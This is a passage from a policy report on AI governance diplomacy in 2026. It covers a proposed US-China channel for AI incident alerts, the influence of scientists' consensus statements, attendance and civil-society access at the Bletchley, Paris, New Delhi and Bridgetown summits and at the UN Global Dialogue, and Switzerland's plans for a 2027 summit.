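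A channel is also useless if one side doesn't answer, as happened in February 2023, when the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, and his counterpart declined. If technical staff on both sides talked every week about small matters, refusing a call would be more noticeable. This is a good reason for the regular contact that Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call "a habit of talking".

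Governments may have an incentive to use the channel, at least for some accidents. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company by mistake. If the United States stays silent, there is a probability *p* that China traces the break-in and takes it for an attack, which would do harm *L* to the United States. Sending an alert would prevent this mistake but do harm *c* through embarrassment and revealed secrets. The alert is worth sending if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If *L* is 20 times *c*, the United States should send it whenever *p* is above 5%.

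A government can benefit from sending an alert even if the other government never sends one, unlike companies A and B, which each gain by racing whatever the other does. This may be why the two governments could agree on a channel but not on red lines. The same reasoning suggests that they will keep quiet about accidents they think nobody can trace. China might also not believe an American alert, since a spy agency caught inside a power company's computers would have good reason to blame a runaway AI agent.

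The US government will often depend on a company to tell it about an accident. California gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, so US officials could learn of one too late to alert China promptly.

### Did the scientists shape the official agenda?

Some of the scientists' proposals resemble what the governments later announced.

| Idea | Scientists | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident reporting** | Venice, September 2024; Tse's hotline, August 2025 | Incident channel, September 2026 |
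| **Human control** | Ditchley, October 2023 | Nuclear weapons, November 2024; military decisions, by Bessent's account, November 2026 |
| **Testing before release** | Ditchley, October 2023; London, April 2026 | On the American agenda, November 2026 |
| **Red lines and registration of models** | Ditchley, October 2023; Beijing, March 2024 | Not in the announcements on the dialogue |
| **Ways to check each other's claims** | Venice, September 2024 | Not in the announcements on the dialogue |

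The scientists came first in every row of the table, but the match between their proposals and the governments' actions is looser than the table suggests. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for an international body through which many countries' safety authorities would agree on incident reporting, whereas the 2026 channel connects two governments. Tse's hotline, which he proposed 13 months before the Washington summit, is a much closer match. On nuclear weapons there is hardly any match, because none of the scientists' three statements up to then asked for human control over the decision to launch them.

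When Xi spoke about human control, he was more likely repeating his own government's policy than borrowing from the scientists. Roytburg noticed that his line echoed what Bengio and others had told the UN Security Council a day earlier. But China had already called for AI to always remain under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, about two weeks before the Ditchley statement came out.

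The London text and the May agreement may also share a cause, the AI model Mythos. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of short comments by specialists, Lizzi Lee attributes the momentum before the May summit at least partly to Mythos. She writes that Chinese officials first dismissed the model as American hype, then began to worry that American companies would deny China such tools while Chinese networks remained exposed to them. The scientists who met in London that April had just seen the same model. The London text says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate, which fits the May agreement well. But Tsinghua posted the text only on 27 May, so it isn't clear that officials had seen it before the summit.

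There is no clear link between the scientists' known contacts with officials and the alert proposal either. IDAIS describes meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) says the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, though this is the organisers' own account of their guests' reaction. But by Bessent's account, the alert proposal came from Washington.

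The scientists may still have had influence by making the idea of cooperation familiar, so that an official who needed a modest proposal in September 2026 had one available. Evangelista could trace Soviet scientists' influence on arms control only after archives opened and participants published memoirs. A dated briefing paper that cited one of the statements, or an official's account of where the alert idea came from, would be better evidence of influence on the AI talks than any comparison of wording.

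### The case for talking and the case for caution

The United States and China would both suffer if terrorists used AI to start an epidemic, or if an AI system escaped everyone's control. They also have an interest in not mistaking an accident for an attack. These reasons to talk don't require trust, and they are strongest when relations are bad, because a suspicious government is more likely to misread what it sees.

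Some former American officials add a more self-interested reason for talking. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society event that talks let the United States see where China is going with AI and understand its vulnerabilities, perhaps even "how to exploit" them. Chinese officials can read her remarks too, which gives them a strong reason to say little in such talks.

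The same worry exists in Washington. In a White House memo, Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). A discussion of how to test a model for hacking ability could easily reveal how good the model is. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Officials could, for example, explain how they classify incidents without describing the model involved.

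In the DigiChina collection, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute goes further, arguing that Washington should at least consider including China in arrangements that let defenders use powerful models to repair their systems. If Chinese companies can't fix a flaw in their copies of widely used software, American users are in danger too. But spies could use the same models to find flaws, so sharing repairs would be much safer than sharing the model.

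Talks can also be a way to gain time. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Xi used the May summit to try to extend the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. China may have hoped that talking about AI would protect its supply of chips, but on 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the new curbs as a test of the detente.

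Both governments can also use the dialogue to look responsible while they keep racing to develop AI. Trump rejects global rules on AI, and neither an incident channel nor a yearly exchange of testing methods would slow American or Chinese developers. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that because both countries value AI for competition, it is very difficult for them to "take aggressive action together". But Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

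The arguments for caution mostly concern what officials say in the talks and what they concede to secure them. They are weak arguments against the channel itself, which would cost little and would not require either side to hand over models or chips. To test the channel, one government could send an alert about an invented accident, and both could time how long it took to reach someone with the authority to call off a retaliation.

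## Who is invited: the summits, the United Nations and the plans for Geneva

An alert channel between the US and China leaves out the other 191 UN members, although a runaway AI agent could do damage in any of them. Officials from those countries discuss AI risk mostly at the summits and the UN, and what they hear depends partly on who else is there. A government tester might tell 20 officials in private how a model got past its safeguards, but is unlikely to do so in front of journalists and the developer's competitors.

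### What the attendance figures count

About 100 people attended Bletchley, over 1,000 attended Paris, and New Delhi had 600,000 recorded participants, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, a Brookings commentary by Alanoca and Okolo (2026). The first two figures cover invited guests. New Delhi was the first summit open to people without an invitation, and its total includes students who spent an afternoon at its large trade exhibition.

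The table adds the two UN meetings held in 2026.

| Meeting | Reported attendance | Who could come |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 100 | Invited guests |
| Paris, February 2025 | Over 1,000 | Invited guests |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 600,000 | The general public, but not to everything |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | 2,200 to 4,200, depending on who counted | All UN members, and organisations that registered |
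| Bridgetown, November 2026 | Over 250 | Governments, companies, testing institutes, academics and civil society |

A more useful number would be how many people outside government saw each summit's draft declaration while negotiators could still change it, but the hosts don't publish that.

Britain published a list of the organisations at Bletchley. It lists 28 governments including Britain's own, seven international bodies, about 40 companies and industry groups (about a third of the total), and about 45 universities, think tanks and charities. That makes roughly 120 organisations, so the usual figure of 100 people is probably a little low.

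About half of the organisations in Britain's single category for academics and civil society were universities or research institutes. Several of the others, such as the Center for AI Safety, specialise in the severe risks that Britain wanted to discuss. Britain also invited critics who focus on present harms, including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. The list includes a trade association for British technology firms but no trade union. Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations, including the Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, complained to Sunak that he had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. A union could have told ministers how employers were already using AI to manage staff, which few of the guests would have known at first hand.

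The totals for Paris and New Delhi have no similar breakdown, so they can't show whether academics or campaigners became a larger share of the guests.

### Access in New Delhi

India went further than earlier hosts to involve people outside government. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that India set up working groups and expert groups before the summit and accredited preparatory events run by many kinds of organisation. Civil society groups held sessions in the main programme. France had also used working groups, and a steering committee with outside members, but it restricted access to the main summit.

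India did not admit civil society on the Thursday that Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives. Guterres told the summit the same day that the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires", UN India reported.

Alanoca and Okolo report further complaints from Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office. The summit clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. The organisers also scheduled the only all-women panel, where Nelson raised these points, in a distant room for the last session of the last day.

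Hickok and colleagues organise civil society events at these summits, so they have an interest in better access. But attending the leaders' day would have done little to change the declaration, which was almost finished by then. Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox", in which hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak but rarely let it help set the agenda.

A seat on the leaders' day would have been more useful for challenging the other speakers' claims. At the summit, Altman played down AI's energy use by saying that it also takes a lot of energy to "train a human". Alanoca and Okolo call the comparison misleading and argue that such claims go unchallenged when civil society is absent. A minister who hears only the company's version may not know that anyone disputes it.

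### The case for small meetings

Some information, such as the names of the cryptographic methods that Anthropic and OpenAI found to be weak, is too dangerous to give to a large audience. A small meeting also leaves time for questions, and twenty people can go through one test result in an afternoon. If 163 delegations each speak for five minutes, the speeches alone take more than 13 hours, which is most of a two-day conference.

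The weakness of this case is that outsiders can't tell whether a closed meeting was frank. Company heads may have spoken candidly about testing at Bletchley, but some were still slow to let Britain test their models afterwards. Organisers can reduce the problem by publishing what people said without naming them. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) does this for a private discussion in July among participants in the Forum for Cooperation on AI. It reports that several participants thought testing should continue after a model's release.

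A small meeting can also have a varied guest list. A host with 30 seats could invite a model tester, a Kenyan regulator, a hospital IT manager and a union official, and still leave most of the seats for governments. Bletchley's small size was necessary for a frank discussion, but its weighting towards frontier AI was not.

### Asking the public

In 2023 the British campaign group Connected by Data recruited eleven members of the public by lot to follow the events around the Bletchley summit. They had no seats at the summit itself, so they met at the AI Fringe, a separate programme. After hearing from experts for several days, they made recommendations, including that citizens should continue to have a say in how governments manage AI.

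In late 2024, France's partners, including the non-profit The Future Society, ran a larger consultation for the Paris summit, which drew more than 10,000 people and about 200 organisations. The organisations' priorities included agreed limits for dangerous systems and public checks on whether companies had kept their earlier promises, but governments put neither into the Paris statement. The statement does cover the future of work, another topic of the consultation, but France had already chosen that as a theme.

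An online consultation attracts people who already care about the subject, so 10,000 replies are weaker evidence of public opinion than a well-chosen sample of 1,000 would be. Eleven people chosen by lot are too few to represent a country, but they can hear evidence and change their minds. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did that kind of study in 1976 and had real influence, because the city council had halted the riskier experiments until they reported back. No comparable decision depended on the British or French exercise. A summit host could at least promise to answer the ten most common requests in writing and give a reason for each one it rejects.

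### The UN's Global Dialogue

Any of the UN's 193 members can attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance without an invitation from a host. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that also created the scientific panel, limits the Dialogue to two days a year and to civil uses of AI. Each meeting includes speeches by governments, a presentation of the panel's annual report and discussions on set themes. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary.

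Accounts of the attendance vary a good deal:

- UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the event's own web page, gives delegations from 163 countries.
- CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* has the same number of countries, with more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations.
- EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service, has more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants.
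- Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) has 2,200 participants from over 100 countries.

The figure of 163 countries is probably the most reliable, because the organisers kept it after they had time to check. It means that about 30 UN members did not attend, although Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, spoke of 193 nations taking part together. He later said that 111 of the countries present had never before joined any discussion on AI.

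The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who talked about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. For the EU, Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, warned against a race to the bottom. Speakers in the sessions on particular themes had to sign up beforehand, according to a UN transcript. This shares out time fairly but makes it hard to have a debate.

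The co-chairs consulted widely for six months before the meeting and received over 1,500 written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, data and computing power to use and manage AI. Most other groups put safety first.

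This complicates a common explanation, that severe risk disappeared from the summit declarations because too many people were taking part. Inviting more governments may well move a meeting towards capacity-building, but inviting more academics and campaigners could move it back towards safety. The evidence is only suggestive, because people chose whether to write in, and "safety" can mean protecting children from chatbots as well as preventing loss of control.

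In the end, safety did less well in the co-chairs' summary than in the submissions. They saw emerging agreement in four areas, listed in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

1. AI could do a great deal for development, provided countries weigh its opportunities against its risks.
2. Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so closing them needs steady investment.
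3. Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage.
4. No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

Few governments, if any, would disagree with any of the four. None mentions testing frontier models or keeping control of them, although one of the four themed sessions was on safe and trustworthy AI.

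Governments did not negotiate the summary, which gives it less political weight, as *UN AI Governance* by Global Partners Digital points out. But no government could block a sentence either, so the co-chairs were free to report disagreements plainly. Next year's co-chairs could list which governments want compulsory testing and which oppose it. Such a list would be more useful to scientists deciding whom to brief than another statement that everyone accepts.

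Scientists had a formal place in the programme but little influence on the diplomats. The panel published its report on 1 July and presented it on the 6th, so delegations had five days to read it. Finlay, who heads Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, led the Dialogue's work on safety. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they write that scientists and diplomats work separately and have "no structured way to talk to one another". They had little reason to exaggerate this failing, because they had led the work themselves. They want a formal way for the panel's evidence to reach negotiators before the next meeting, and a trust fund like the climate panel's to pay for people who can't afford to attend.

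The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. It may be the last. Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised noted that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, whereas the panel's members serve for three years. The General Assembly can extend both when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, its wider agreement on digital technology.

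### Bridgetown, November 2026

Barbados and the UN held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers had expected about 150 people, in person and online, but more than 250 took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The summit was much closer in size to Bletchley than to New Delhi. It showed that a small safety meeting can give a prominent place to countries with no frontier AI developer.

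Those countries are more vulnerable to some accidents than the countries that build the models. According to Global Issues, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer incidents, while low-income countries have six. There are about two dozen low-income countries, so most of them have no team.

allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed in an interview that a frontier company should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in her country. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models, and said the switch should be a condition of buying the product. None of the declarations from the four AI summits contains either idea.

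Her switch would help if a model that Barbados had bought malfunctioned in its hospitals or ministries, provided they could manage without it for a while. It would not stop an agent running on computers abroad from attacking the bank. Barbados would need the developer to stop the agent, and then a court that could make the developer pay. Barbados is also too small a market to set terms alone, so it would need to act with other customers, as the Canadian ambassador David Lametti suggested in September. President Macron argued in a video message that companies should have to accept certain safety principles before they can sell in a market. He was referring to the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

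Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica, he wants it to include common safety measures and approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to apply all this. He wants governments to develop it within a year and back it with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That deadline would fall in November 2027, almost eleven months after he leaves office, so someone else will have to press for it.

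Gill said the framework is "not a treaty, it's not regulation", and that countries could use it to build their own safety arrangements. A country like Barbados could adopt some parts without anyone's permission, such as a rule that local banks and hospitals must report AI incidents. It could also test released models in its own language or dialect. But it can't evaluate an unreleased model unless the developer, probably an American or Chinese company, grants access. The General Assembly could adopt the framework by majority vote, as it did the list of panel members, but a vote won against American opposition would not give countries access to any company's unreleased models.

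The summit also produced a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed creating shared regional pools of AI chips and supporting an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded Finland and Norway's joint call for control of frontier models, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. By then 32 countries and the European Commission had signed that call, up from 22 countries in September.

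Even at a summit named for safety, much of the agreed action was about access to computing power. That access can help with safety, since a country needs computers and trained people to test a model. But a shared pool of chips could be used entirely to run chatbots, so donors who care about safety would have to reserve some of it for testing.

### What reformers want and what Switzerland plans

In July 2026 Velasco and colleagues updated their advice on the summit series. They welcomed the wider participation in Paris and New Delhi, but thought informal organisation and agendas set by each host were limiting the summits' long-term effect. They renewed their call for two tracks of participation, a more durable secretariat and agendas coordinated from one summit to the next. They also wanted separate technical meetings, so that greater public involvement would not displace work on frontier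 AI.

The two tracks here are parts of a summit, not the Track 1 and Track 2 of diplomacy. One could be an open programme for anyone interested, and the other a smaller meeting on the most capable models. Hickok and colleagues want nearly the opposite, "mingled tracks" in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. They have good reason to worry about separate tracks, because the New Delhi summit in effect already had two, and the public's track had no influence.

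The proposals are compatible if civil society also has seats in the smaller meeting. A host could reserve, say, a quarter of the places for academics and campaigners, let their organisations choose who fills them, and publish an unattributed summary afterwards. Some subjects, such as the details of an unrepaired flaw, would still have to be limited to officials and testers.

Both groups agree that the series needs permanent staff, but some organisations that could employ them would not suit every government. The UN already has a secretariat for the Global Dialogue, which the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO coordinate. But the United States opposes a UN role in governing AI and might stay away from a UN-run summit. The OECD includes the United States but neither China nor India. Host governments could avoid both problems by lending the staff for the small core team that Velasco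 and colleagues wanted in 2025, though the team would still need to know who the next host is. Hickok and colleagues noted in April that the United Arab Emirates had said it would co-host in 2027 and host in 2028, but that nobody had confirmed this.

Switzerland will hold the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) summarises the plans the government set out in August. The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are the use of AI for innovation, well-being and social progress, and the conditions for developing and using it responsibly.

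| What Velasco and colleagues want | What Switzerland announced in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two tracks of participation | Governments, international organisations, scientists, business and civil society will attend; no separate tracks |
| A more durable secretariat | A government delegate and several Swiss ministries, for this summit |
| Agendas coordinated between summits | A motto and two priorities of Switzerland's own |
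| Technical meetings on frontier AI | None |

The plans are an outline, though Switzerland may have added to them since. Its choice of Fabiola Gianotti as the delegate in charge is promising. She is a physicist who ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. CERN belongs to more than 20 governments, so she has long experience of explaining difficult science to officials who control funding.

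Switzerland has also said that sponsors will have no influence on the summit's direction, official agenda or political results. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't address the complaint about New Delhi, which was that company heads were in the hall with the leaders while civil society was outside. A sponsor could obey the rule and still get a seat that a rights group can't. People could check whether this happened if Switzerland published the guest list for the leaders' sessions, sorted by type of organisation as Britain's was.

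Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities, so the cost of attending will exclude some people even if nobody intends it. Alanoca and Okolo want the organisers to help people who would struggle with the cost or the visa. Switzerland expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on the summit. If it cost 3,000 francs to bring someone from Africa or Asia, a tenth of that budget would pay for about 200 people, roughly twice as many as attended Bletchley.

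Those people would have more influence if they arrived before the text was finished. The Dialogue in New York ends seven weeks before the Geneva summit opens, and officials from most of the same governments will be there. Switzerland could publish a draft declaration in April and ask for comments in New York. Negotiators may object that it is harder to give way once their first position is public. In that case, Switzerland could publish only the questions it wants the declaration to answer.
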